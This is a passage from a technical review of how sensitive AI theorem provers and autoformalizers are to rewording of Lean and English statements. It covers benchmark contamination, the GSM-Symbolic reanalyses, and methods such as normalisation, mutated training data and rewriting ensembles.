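None of this is a failure of invariance, because a prover should do worse on a harder theorem. But it can mislead anyone who compares scores from different releases of miniF2F, since a prover could lose nine points between releases without being at all sensitive to wording. Tests such as miniF2F-rw avoid this problem by comparing each variant with the seed it came from. If the seed is too easy, its certified variants are too, so the comparison remains fair.

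### Paraphrases of the English problem

Wording can matter before a prover starts work. If a problem is written in English, an autoformalizer first has to translate it into Lean, and paraphrasing the English can change the translation.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, tested this with 60 fixed rules for rephrasing English, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". Each rule changes only one feature of the text and leaves the formulas unchanged. The researchers applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 miniF2F problems. They had four OpenAI models and three open models with 7 billion parameters translate the original and rephrased versions, then compared the translations with BEq+.

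They report that the two translations were equivalent in only 19–56% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures are hard to interpret. They define a pair as equivalent only if both translations compile, but for the OpenAI models both compiled in just 7–21% of pairs, so the published rates must have been calculated some other way.

The compilation results are clearer. Here are GPT-5.4's results on 299 pairs of undergraduate theorems:

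| Translations that compile | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 9.7% |
| Only the original wording | 2.0% |
| Only the paraphrase | 1.7% |
| Neither | 86.6% |

The models rarely wrote valid Lean for either wording, so in most pairs both translations failed. Across the four OpenAI models and the two datasets, a paraphrase changed whether the translation compiled in about 3–11% of pairs, and it repaired a failed translation about as often as it broke a working one. The models are therefore sensitive to wording, but much less than the headline figures suggest, and their low success rate on both wordings is the larger problem.

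On the undergraduate theorems, 34–50% of the compilation failures came from names that don't exist in Mathlib, such as `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`. On miniF2F, faulty syntax was more common. When both translations compiled, they usually had the same meaning and nearly the same structure.

A translation can compile and still be wrong, and automatic judges can miss many of the errors. Ospanov and colleagues found that a language model accepted 97.5% of one system's translations of the miniF2F test problems, while human experts accepted 62.7%.

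One pair from the paraphrase study is relevant to provers, though. The problem is to show that an equation has infinitely many solutions among the quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the real numbers. When the text was "there is an infinite number", o4-mini wrote that the set of solutions is infinite. When Feng and colleagues changed this to "there exists an infinite number", it wrote that there is a one-to-one function from the natural numbers into the solutions. Both translations are correct, but BEq+ failed to prove them equivalent. If a prover does better on one form than the other, its chance of success would depend on the English wording, even though it receives only the Lean statement.

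## What an invariance gap shows about a prover

Researchers often take an invariance gap as evidence that a prover relies on surface patterns. Zhao and colleagues, for example, draw this conclusion from the low scores on their reworked inequalities. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The prover succeeds less often on T′ than on T.
2. T and T′ have the same content and differ only in form.
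3. A prover that reasoned about the content would succeed equally often on both.
4. Therefore, this prover relies on surface patterns instead of reasoning about the content.

The third premise is too strong. Converting one form into the other can take work, so even a competent prover may have a small gap. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because the premises establish at most that the form of a statement affects the prover's success. The people who struggled with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, for example, were still reasoning about the puzzle.

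A more modest conclusion is that the prover is brittle, meaning that its success rate changes a lot when a statement's form changes in ways a competent prover could easily undo. This definition describes the prover's behaviour without specifying its cause.

### Brittleness and other weaknesses

A prover can also fail because it memorised one proof, because it is weak in general, or because it knows the mathematics but not Lean. Here are invented success rates for four provers on one problem:

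| Prover | Seed | Three variants | Same problem in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, memorised the seed's proof | 95% | 40%, 40%, 40% | 50% |
| B, brittle | 60% | 90%, 50%, 10% | 60% |
| C, weak in general | 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| D, weak in Lean | 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 90% |

Prover A's seed score overstates its ability, but the prover does equally well on all the other wordings. Prover B's success varies even among wordings it has never seen. Provers C and D have no gap, and a test that used only Lean could not distinguish them.

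The MathAdv benchmark includes questions that help separate C from D. One of its Lean problems is to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries. In two companion questions, the model has to give the formula without a Lean proof and pick the most useful theorem from a list. Yuan and colleagues found that models often identified a promising approach but failed to turn it into a valid Lean proof.

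Zhao and colleagues similarly report that OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, reliably solved composed inequalities of the kind that Lean provers fail on. But o3 is a different model, so its success doesn't show whether the Lean provers can find the argument. A better test would give one model both wordings in English and both in Lean. If the gap appeared only in Lean, the difficulty would lie in writing the formal proof.

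### Five explanations for a gap

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The seed was in the training data | Seeds beat variants, but the variants score alike | Seeds published after training ended |
| The variant's style is unfamiliar | Success falls as the wording becomes less conventional | Variants in the benchmark's own style |
| The new form suits Lean's tactics less well | Fixed tactics also solve fewer variants | The same tactics without a model |
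| The variants are harder | Most provers fail on the same variants | Variants chosen at random from the permitted rewrites |
| Chance | The gap shrinks in a second run | New attempts at the same statements |

If either of the last two causes explained the gap, it would not show that the prover is brittle. Unfamiliar style and unsuitable tactics still count as brittleness, because a prover that fails when `S.card = 2` becomes `2 = S.card` is brittle whatever the reason. Training on the seed is an intermediate case, because it can create a gap between the seed and its variants in a prover that is otherwise steady, like prover A.

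Seeds published after a prover was trained can help estimate how much of its gap on older seeds comes from having seen them in training. Suppose the prover does 7 points better on old seeds than on their variants, and 2 points better on new seeds than on their variants. If the two sets of seeds are equally difficult and the same process produced their variants, style and added difficulty should affect both gaps equally. The other 5 points of the gap on old seeds are then probably due to exposure in training.

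**Style.** Olejniczak and colleagues have a measure of unfamiliarity that they call theorem surprise. For a statement with tokens T₁, …, Tₗ, it is

−(1/l) Σ log p(Tᵢ | the prompt and the earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the prover gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 0.69, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3. They use this measure to select rewordings, but it could also help to test the explanation. Among the variants of one problem, those with higher surprise should have lower success rates. Surprise cannot separate style from exposure, though, because a statement can look familiar either because the model saw it in training or because it saw many like it.

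A cleaner test would use rewordings that Lean reads as exactly the same statement:

```lean
(x : ℝ) (h : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 4
(x : ℝ) (h : GT.gt x 2) : GT.gt (x ^ 2) 4
```

`GT.gt` is Lean's full name for the symbol >, so both lines produce the same proof state and every tactic works equally well on both. If a whole-proof prover did worse on the second line, the cause could only be the difference in text.

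Some indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar input can hurt a prover's performance. Yuan and colleagues found that hints in ordinary language improved the results of general-purpose models but could make specialised provers worse. The hints added useful information, so the harm may have come from prompts unlike those the provers were trained on.

**Lean's tactics.** To test this explanation, we can run a fixed script on every version without any language model:

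```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by
  first | omega | nlinarith | decide
```

The script tries three automatic tactics in turn. `nlinarith` proves this version but needs a hint for the equivalent 2ab ≤ a² + b². If the script solved noticeably fewer variants than seeds, the tactics would explain at least part of the gap.

Another option is to normalise both forms with a tactic such as `ring_nf` before testing the prover, which shows how much of the gap a simple routine could remove. This doesn't identify the cause, because normalising also changes the style. If both forms become the same text, the gap will disappear whatever caused it.

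If several provers fail on the same variants of a statement, those variants are probably harder, but if each prover fails on different ones, the cause is more likely the provers themselves. Provers trained on similar data may share weaknesses, however, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Contamination of formal benchmarks

Contamination, the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data, is a serious concern for formal benchmarks because their statements are public. Zhao and colleagues consider ProofNet and PutnamBench susceptible to it. MiniF2F has been public since 2021, and its problems, many of which have published solutions, come largely from competitions and textbooks.

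How contamination affects an invariance gap depends on what the model saw. A Lean proof of the seed helps most with the seed's own wording. A solution in ordinary language explains the mathematics, which is the same for every equivalent version, so it should help with all of them. An invariance test can therefore completely miss contamination from ordinary-language solutions.

Zhao and colleagues in effect contaminated a prover on purpose by training Goedel-Prover-SFT on data that included proofs of their AM-GM seeds. The gap between those seeds and their Type II variants grew from about 35 to 75 percentage points. Exposure can therefore create a very large gap, at least after such concentrated training.

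Accidental exposure is harder to detect. The mutated problems in MiniF2F-ALF don't isolate it, because some of them may be harder than the originals. Comparing the two halves of miniF2F comes closer. The halves contain similar problems, which Olejniczak and colleagues reworded in the same way, but developers use the validation half while building their models.

At pass@8, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning has a gap 5.3 points larger on the validation half than on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues suggest model selection as the cause. Training on the validation problems is a more direct possible cause, since DeepSeek's paper on the model describes using them in training and keeping only the test problems for evaluation.

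The difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If the gaps on individual problems have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of 25 × √(2/244) ≈ 2.3 points. The two early Goedel provers also have larger gaps on the validation half, but only by 1 to 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Gaps that exposure doesn't explain

GPT-5.4 wrote the variants after the provers were trained, so exposure to the seeds doesn't explain why success varies among them. Exposure also doesn't explain why, on some problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed in all 64 attempts at the seed but succeeded in all 16 at a rewording. If the model had memorised a proof of the seed, it should have done better on the seed.

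The program that produced those rewordings used simplifying tactics and selected for low theorem surprise, so the new versions may have been easier for Lean's tactics, more familiar to the prover, or both. Writing the new versions in an unfamiliar notation that Lean treats the same way, such as `GT.gt`, would help separate these explanations.

Gaps also tend to be smaller for provers with a reasoning mode, perhaps because the model does part of the conversion while it reasons. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain this for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On the validation half, its gap is 2.2 points with eight reasoning attempts, which use about 25,000 tokens, and 4.2 points with 64 attempts without reasoning, which use about 22,000. But reasoning brings no such improvement on the test half.

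Reading the model's reasoning would test this more directly. If the conversion is what helps, then in successful attempts at a variant, the model should often rewrite the statement in a more standard form before starting the proof.

This model's gap most plausibly has a mixture of causes. Training on the validation problems probably explains much of the extra loss on that half. The variation among rewordings is real brittleness, but it doesn't prove that the model never reasons about the content.

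### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A similar argument about language models in general began in 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting questions.

Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1% for Gemma2-9b, but only from 95.0% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

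In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 63.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

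The versions with new numbers have different answers, so they are not equivalent to the originals, and they may also be harder. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, on ICLR Blogposts, gives the example of a question about 62 toys whose template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three calculations correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 4.5 points. The model's actual loss over all the questions was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated loss was less than one point.

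The post also criticised Mirzadeh and colleagues for treating each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Separate tests of each model that allowed for this error found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the post's assumptions, but reject those assumptions and doubt that extensive testing would add much.

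Two of the four significant results may come from errors in the published table. It lists the same score on the new versions, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned variant, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two variants of Llama3-8b also share a score. Gemma-7b is one of the three models that seemed to get worse, and Llama3-8b is the one that seemed to improve.

Neither side's test is ideal. Mirzadeh and colleagues average over 50 sets of new questions, which makes the average so precise that their test can count a one-point loss as significant. The test in the post ignores that the old and new questions share templates, so it can miss real losses.

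A better check compares the score on the originals with the spread of scores on the 50 new sets. The original score is 3.3 standard deviations above the average for Phi-2, 2.6 for Gemma2-9b and practically zero for GPT-4o. Some of the losses were therefore probably real, but the effect was far from universal.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez came to a similar conclusion in a later reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They tested 20 of the open models again, using a statistical model that allows for the shared templates, and found a significant change in eight before correcting for the number of models. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. When they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

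The remaining losses had more than one cause. Phi-2's gap disappeared when the model wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had been making calculation errors. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learnt patterns. All the models they tested were small and fairly old.

Ambiguity may explain much of the drop in accuracy when irrelevant details are added to questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original study's questions with irrelevant details had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the added details could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a remark that three baskets in a basketball game were later confirmed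 as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 details irrelevant. On the questions with those details, all three models, including GPT-4o from the original study, lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A filter this strict might also remove details that are irrelevant but tempting, which are the ones the test depends on. However, a second filter kept 36% of the questions, and the losses on those were also indistinguishable from zero.

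Certified rewordings of Lean statements avoid both problems. They don't replace the numbers with larger ones, and a formal statement leaves no doubt about what follows from what. An irrelevant detail in Lean would be an extra hypothesis:

```lean
(x : ℝ) (h : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 4
(x y : ℝ) (h : x > 2) (hy : y < 5) : x ^ 2 > 4
```

The second statement implies the first because we can set y = 0, and the first implies the second because `hy` isn't needed. If a prover did much worse on the second, ambiguity could not explain the gap. Irrelevant formulas are a major cause of instability in SMT solvers, so this would be a useful test for AI provers too.

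### Valid proofs and small gaps

Even a large gap is no reason to doubt the proofs a prover finds. Lean checks each proof the same way, whether the model reasoned its way to it, remembered it or guessed it. A gap does matter for predicting success, because a prover's score on a benchmark's standard wording may be a poor guide to how it will do on a user's own wording.

A small gap doesn't prove understanding either. The tactic `omega` is largely unaffected by the order of terms in a linear equation, but it only follows a fixed procedure. A language model might have a small gap because it trained on many wordings of the same problems or on their solutions in ordinary language.

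Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. By that definition, a test of reasoning needs new problems as well as new wordings, because a model that has learned the solution to an old problem may recognise the problem in any form.

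## Ways to make provers invariant

A smaller invariance gap would make a prover more dependable, regardless of what it showed about the prover's reasoning. Researchers have tried to shrink the gap by changing a model's architecture, its input, its training data and how it uses its attempts. Changes to the architecture or the input can make success rates exactly equal, but only for a narrow range of rewordings. Changing the training data or spreading attempts across rewritten versions of a statement works for a wider range, but the guarantees are weaker.

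### Networks that can't see names or order

The network of Olšák and colleagues takes as input a graph with a node for each clause (a list of statements joined by "or"), each symbol and each distinct term. Names only determine which occurrences share a node, and the links between a clause and its parts have no order. The network therefore ignores the names of symbols and the order of formulas, however it is trained.

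The network is also symmetric under negation. For example, replacing the predicate "open" with "not closed" throughout a set of formulas changes the sign of the vector that represents the predicate and leaves the vectors for the clauses and terms the same.

The guarantee doesn't cover many other rewordings, such as replacing a + b with b + a. The network also only recommends the next step to leanCoP, a small prover that always works on the leftmost unfinished branch of its proof. The order of a clause's parts can therefore still affect the search, even though it doesn't affect the recommendations.

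The network's advice was good for its time. leanCoP solved 5,105 problems choosing steps at random. After one round of training, it solved 13,300 with the network's advice and 8,920 with advice from XGBoost, a learning method based on decision trees. The network and XGBoost differ in much more than symmetry, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over XGBoost is due to symmetry.

Hiding the names takes useful information away from the prover. When Olšák and colleagues trained the network to guess the names of symbols from the structure of the formulas, it got about 65% right. It sometimes confused addition with multiplication, or union with intersection, which obey similar laws. A conversion program had generated almost 40% of the symbol occurrences in their data, and those names were meaningless. Mathlib's names are mostly informative, so a prover that couldn't read them would lose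 more information.

Language models have since overtaken such networks. Olejniczak and colleagues say only that graph-based methods struggled to scale to harder problems. A likely reason is that a language model learns from a huge amount of mathematics and code, in which names and notation mean something, and can write a whole argument. The graph network learned from a few thousand solved problems and chose among the steps leanCoP offered. But a whole-proof language model has none of the graph network's symmetries, and the proof equivariance of simple next-tactic provers doesn't make their success rates equal on equivalent statements.

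One compromise is to give a language model each symbol's position in the syntax tree as well as its text. Olejniczak and colleagues suggest extending this idea to the symmetries of rewriting, but they haven't tried it.

### Rewriting the input to a standard form

A simpler option is to leave the model alone and normalise its input. A program can rename the variables and hypotheses in the order in which they appear:

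```lean
(a b : ℕ) (hab : b = a + 1) : a < b
(n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : n < m
(x₁ x₂ : ℕ) (h₁ : x₂ = x₁ + 1) : x₁ < x₂   -- standard form of both
```

If the prover reads only N(T), the standard form of T, its success probability on T is s(N(T)). Two statements with the same standard form therefore have exactly the same success probability, even with a single attempt. The program turns a proof of the standard form into a proof of the original by putting the old names back.

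The same idea works for more than names. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that compilers and conventional provers often apply rewriting rules to two expressions until no rule applies, then compare the results. Identical results mean the expressions are equivalent, but equivalent expressions can also give different results, since no set of rules can catch every case. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs that the rules reduce to the same form.

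Normalising can also make a problem harder. A routine that multiplies everything out turns 0 ≤ (a − b)² into 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b², which removes the square that `nlinarith` looks for. If a prover succeeded 90% of the time on the factored wording and 40% on the expanded one, normalising might close the gap only by lowering its success rate to 40% on both.

The standard form should therefore be one the prover handles well. We could generate many versions of a statement and pick the one whose text is most predictable to the prover. This still guarantees invariance as long as the search picks the same version from every equivalent starting statement, which is hard to ensure when the search is limited.

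### Training on reworded and mutated statements

Training on variants is meant to teach a prover to cope with them. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolProver*, used a program that parses a Lean statement into a syntax tree and applies seven kinds of rule at random:

- reordering hypotheses;
- commutativity, such as a + b to b + a;
- associativity, such as (a + b) + c to a + (b + c);
- distributivity, such as a(b + c) to ab + ac;
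- De Morgan's laws, such as "not (P and Q)" to "not P or not Q";
- swapping the sides of a symmetric relation, such as a = b to b = a;
- reversing a relation, such as a < b to b > a.

Tian and colleagues regard the variants as equivalent by construction and don't check them. This holds only if the rules take account of types, since swapping the factors of a product is safe for numbers but not for matrices. A mistake would do little harm here, because a false variant could not be proved and so would never enter the training data.

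Before the rewrites, language models took 70,000 theorems and either moved their logic to another branch of mathematics or made them easier or harder, which gave 57,400 usable new statements. The syntax-tree program then expanded these to about 96,700. Two existing provers, one of them the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove the statements, with 50 attempts at each. This produced 39,200 distinct pairs of a statement and a proof.

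This procedure leaves out the wordings that the existing provers couldn't prove, which are the ones a brittle prover most needs to be trained on. Since the rewrites are reversible, one could instead take an existing proof of one wording and add steps that convert a new wording into the proved one. Every variant of a solved problem would then have a proof.

Tian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter prover without reasoning on this data and tested it on Ineq-Comp, whose variants duplicate or replace the variables of an inequality. These are its pass@32 scores, in percent, with different parts of the training data:

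| Training data | Seeds | Variants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 43.3 | 14.9 | 34 |
| With the new problems | 50.4 | 33.1 | 66 |
| With the new problems and their rewrites | 52.2 | 34.0 | 65 |

The score on the variants more than doubled, but nearly all the improvement came with the new problems, which aren't equivalent to the old ones. The equivalent rewrites added only about one point. Some of the improvement may also be due to the proofs, since much stronger provers wrote them and the model in the top row never saw them. Ineq-Comp doesn't test equivalent statements, so the rewrites might have helped more on miniF2F-rw, which didn't exist at the time.

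Leang and colleagues use an even looser mutation scheme. A language model changed each theorem in their training data in the five ways used to make MiniF2F-ALF, only one of which aims to preserve the content. The prover then wrote one proof of each new statement and trained on every answer that contained the right statement. Lean didn't check the proofs, because checking about two million would have taken too long. In a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% were valid, so the full set probably contains more than 200,000 invalid proofs.

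Despite the errors, pass@32 on the test half of miniF2F rose after this stage, from 79.1% to 86.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.0% to 89.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But the models also went through a round of reinforcement learning between the two measurements, which Leang and colleagues say helped only modestly. They didn't train a comparison model on the same number of its own proofs of unmutated statements, so the benefit of the mutations themselves is unknown.

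AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad system, generates many variants of the problem it is trying to solve, such as special cases and generalisations, trains on them by reinforcement learning, and then returns to the original. Leang and colleagues say this takes a lot of compute, because each variant needs a proof checked by Lean before it can enter the training data.

This method is designed to solve one hard problem, not to equalise success across wordings. Two equivalent statements would lead to two separate training runs, which might use many of the same variants but would not necessarily succeed equally often. Even measuring the gap would take a great deal of compute, since each attempt would include a training run.

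None of this training guarantees invariance. It rewards EvolProver and the Pythagoras models for correct proofs but doesn't penalize them for doing better on one wording than on another. Such a penalty would be risky because a model could avoid it by getting worse at the easier wording.

### Dividing attempts among rewrites

A rewriting ensemble needs no training. It gives the prover several versions of the same statement and accepts a proof of any of them. The program of Olejniczak and colleagues works as follows:

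1. **Find rewrites.** For each hypothesis and the goal, it searches Mathlib's reversible lemmas, keeping the 15 most promising rewrites at each step and taking up to two steps. It discards results with a larger or deeper syntax tree than the original. It also tries swapping terms and running tactics such as `simp` and `ring_nf`.
2. **Combine them.** It picks a version of each hypothesis and the goal at random, favouring the original and the higher-ranked rewrites. It does this 20 times and removes duplicates. GPT-5.4 then turns each resulting proof state into an ordinary Lean statement.
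3. **Rank the statements** by theorem surprise, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the prover. The seven least surprising statements join the original.
4. **Divide the attempts** equally among the eight versions.
5. **Carry any proof back** by putting the rewriting steps in front of it, and check the result against the original statement.

The last step is easy to see in a small case:

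```lean
theorem original (n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : 1 + n = m := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]   -- the rewrite: goal is now n + 1 = m
  exact h.symm        -- the prover's proof of the rewritten statement
```

If GPT-5.4 or the rewriting program makes a mistake, Lean will reject the combined proof, so the user may lose some attempts but will never receive a false theorem.

To see why dividing the attempts can help, suppose a theorem has two forms. The prover's success probability is 0 on one and 0.5 on the other, and it has eight attempts:

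| Use of the eight attempts | Calculation | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| All on one form chosen at random | ½ × (1 − 0.5⁸) | 49.8% |
| Four on each form | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 93.8% |
| All on the easier form | 1 − 0.5⁸ | 99.6% |

Putting all eight attempts on the easier form would be best, but the user doesn't know which form is easier. Without the ensemble, the chance of a proof is 0% or 99.6%, depending on the wording the user chooses. With four attempts on each form, it is 93.8% either way. The ensemble is therefore perfectly invariant in this example, but it lowers the chance of a proof by about 6 points for users who would have chosen the easier form.

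The loss can be much larger. Suppose each attempt at the original statement succeeds with probability 0.5 and attempts at all seven rewrites always fail. Eight attempts at the original would find a proof 99.6% of the time. An ensemble that splits eight attempts evenly across the versions tries the original only once, so its chance of a proof is 50%. It needs 64 attempts to reach 99.6%.

### Two theorems about ensembles

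Let N be the total number of attempts and K the number of versions T₁, …, Tₖ, where K divides N. If the attempts are independent, the ensemble's success probability is

1 − E[(1 − s(T₁))^(N/K) × ⋯ × (1 − s(Tₖ))^(N/K)],

where E is the average over the random choice of versions. Olejniczak and colleagues prove two results about this quantity.

**The limit theorem.** As K and the number of attempts per version grow without limit, the ensemble's success probabilities on any two equivalent statements approach the same value. This assumes that if the program can produce a version from one statement, its probability of producing that version from each equivalent statement approaches 1 as K grows.

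The proof shows that this value is always 0 or 1. If the prover has any chance of proving some version, the ensemble will eventually include that version and try it often enough to succeed. If it has no chance of proving any version, the ensemble always fails.

This adds little, because the chance of proving T by ordinary repeated attempts also approaches 1 whenever s(T) > 0. A language model that samples from its full range of outputs has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its token limit, so s(T) is rarely exactly 0. Olejniczak and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling has the same limit and say that the ensemble is useful when the budget is finite. Their program also doesn't meet the first assumption, since it takes at most two library steps and keeps only seven rewrites.

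**The monotonicity theorem** applies to a fixed budget. It assumes that every permitted rewrite can be reversed and that the versions' success probabilities are independent draws from one distribution, so we can't tell in advance which version will be easier. Under these assumptions, increasing K never lowers the expected chance of a proof, and raises it if the success probabilities vary.

The proof rests on the fact that the average of a power is at least the power of the average. For example, suppose each version has a success probability of 0 or 0.5 with equal chance, and there are eight attempts. The chance of a proof is 49.8% with one version, 71.8% with two, 84.7% with four and 90.0% with eight. (Two versions do worse here than in the table because both may turn out to be the hopeless kind.)

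In the tests on miniF2F-rw, success rose as the ensemble grew from two to four to eight variants. But the theorem compares an ensemble with a single random version, not with the original wording. The provers do better on the original wording of miniF2F than on a typical variant, which violates the assumption that all versions come from the same distribution. So only experiments can show whether an ensemble beats the original wording.

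### Results of the ensembles

These are the scores on miniF2F, in percent, with all attempts on the original wording or divided among the original and seven rewrites:

| Prover | Half | Original, pass@8 | Ensemble, pass@8 | Original, pass@64 | Ensemble, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Validation | 57.7 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Test | 51.7 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
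| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Validation | 58.6 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Test | 52.9 | 49.1 | 59.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Validation | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Test | 61.7 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

The ensemble helped DeepSeek-Prover-V2 throughout, but Goedel-Prover-SFT always did best on the original wording. Most of the differences are small. On the test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's gains are about two problems out of 244. Its larger gains on the validation half may be slightly inflated, because Olejniczak and colleagues used that half to choose the details of the method.

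The ensemble's gain depends partly on how its Lean statements are written. At 64 attempts on the validation half, the basic version raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 79.5% to 80.1%. Adding commutativity rules and mixing rewrites of different hypotheses raised it to 80.6%. Having GPT-5.4 write the final statements, instead of a simple conversion program, raised it to 81.5%, so almost half of the total gain came from tidier Lean.

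The clearest success is on Ineq-Comp, again with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. At pass@64, its score on the variants rose from 37.3% to 45.5%, about 12 more problems out of 150, while its score on the seeds fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. The ratio of the variant score to the seed score rose from 56% to 70%, partly because the seed score fell. Goedel-Prover-DPO gained less on the variants, from 15.3% to 17.0%, but also improved on the seeds.

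At pass@32, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with the ensemble proved 40.8% of the Ineq-Comp variants and EvolProver proved 34.0%, with nearly equal ratios (64% and 65%). The ensemble had a stronger prover to start from, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 already proved 34.8% without it. The ensemble added 6 points to that, while EvolProver gained 19 over its own starting point. But EvolProver needed new training and tens of thousands of proofs from stronger models, while the ensemble works with an existing prover. The two methods could be combined.

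A prover can also use extra computation to reason. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 64 attempts in an ensemble without reasoning use roughly as many tokens as eight attempts with reasoning. The ensemble did better by 3.4 points on the validation half of miniF2F (81.5% against 78.1%), and reasoning did better by the same amount on the test half (71.0% against 67.6%). The ensemble doesn't always help a prover that already reasons. At pass@32 on the test half, it raised Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B from 71.3% to 74.4% but lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 75.0% to 74.2%.

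These experiments measure accuracy more directly than invariance. On miniF2F, the program always started from the original wording. A direct test would start it from each certified variant of a problem and compare the results. The closest evidence comes from ensembles of eight variants from miniF2F-rw. At pass@8 on the validation half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score varied by about 0.3 points between random selections of eight variants, compared with 1.1 points between selections of one. Overlap explains part of this reduction, because a problem has only about 12 variants and two selections of eight will usually share some.

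### Searching for better formalisations

When a problem starts out in English, there is no original Lean statement to rewrite, so a program can look for several formalisations instead. *FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) begins with statements from an autoformalizer and keeps an archive of those that compile. A second language model edits them, repairs faulty ones and combines parts of different ones. If the search stalls, syntax-tree rewrites like EvolProver's provide new versions. The system can call its language models up to 100 times per problem to write or repair statements. Another model judges which statements match the English, and the prover divides 64 attempts among those.

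The prover plays no part in the search. The hope is that a varied enough collection will include a statement that suits it.

With Goedel-Prover-V2-32B as the prover, Lu and colleagues obtained complete proofs for 13 of 100 problems in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, and 45 of 186 in ProofNet. A control with the same models but no archive yielded 9 and 40. A simpler method, which used only the autoformalizer to sample and repair statements independently, yielded 8 and 46. The archive may help on combinatorics, but the results differ by only a few problems.

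A rewriting ensemble has to prove the original statement in the end, but FormalEvolve has no such check. If the judge accepts a statement that is easier than the English problem, a proof of it counts as a success. Human reviewers found that 41 of the 58 solved problems had a fully faithful statement, so some of the variation in success between formalisations comes from differences in what they claim. The simpler sampling methods had similar numbers of serious errors, so the archive didn't obviously increase them.

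Using several formalisations could still make a system less sensitive to the English wording. Lu and colleagues didn't test this by paraphrasing the problems.

### Whether an invariance test remains informative

A test of invariance is less informative once provers have trained on its transformations. EvolProver's training included swapping the sides of equations, reordering products and replacing < with >, and GPT-5.4 used all of these changes when it wrote miniF2F-rw. A small gap on miniF2F-rw would therefore show that EvolProver can handle these changes, but not whether it can handle others. The training would still be worthwhile, because people write equations both ways round and a prover that handles both is more useful to them.

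To find out whether the skill is more general, researchers should keep some kinds of rewrite out of training. For example, a prover could train on swapped equations and reordered sums, then be tested on divisibility claims rewritten as remainders. Held-out tests matter because, in the fine-tuning trial on Ineq-Comp, practice with composed inequalities helped on the seeds used in training but not on others. Leang and colleagues used one mutation scheme for both training and testing, so a small drop in performance on their benchmark would be weak evidence of general robustness.

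Both the problems and the rewrites have to be new. Tian and colleagues made sure no training statement had the same initial proof state as a benchmark statement. This check would miss a reworded benchmark problem, because even renaming a hypothesis changes the proof state. Leang and colleagues also searched for similar texts and proofs, which should catch more.

An ensemble can remove a gap in success rates without changing the model. In the example with two forms, the ensemble succeeds equally often on both, although the model's own success probabilities are still 0 and 0.5. Someone who only wants proofs can ignore the model's gap, but finding out what the model has learned requires testing it without the ensemble.

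Extra attempts can also hide a gap in success rates, even without rewriting. A fair test of an ensemble should therefore give the plain prover the same number of tokens and use problems that neither solves nearly every time. It should also include rewordings that the ensemble's own lemmas can't undo in two steps, such as a sum over a different index set. Otherwise the ensemble may just be reversing the steps that produced the variants.
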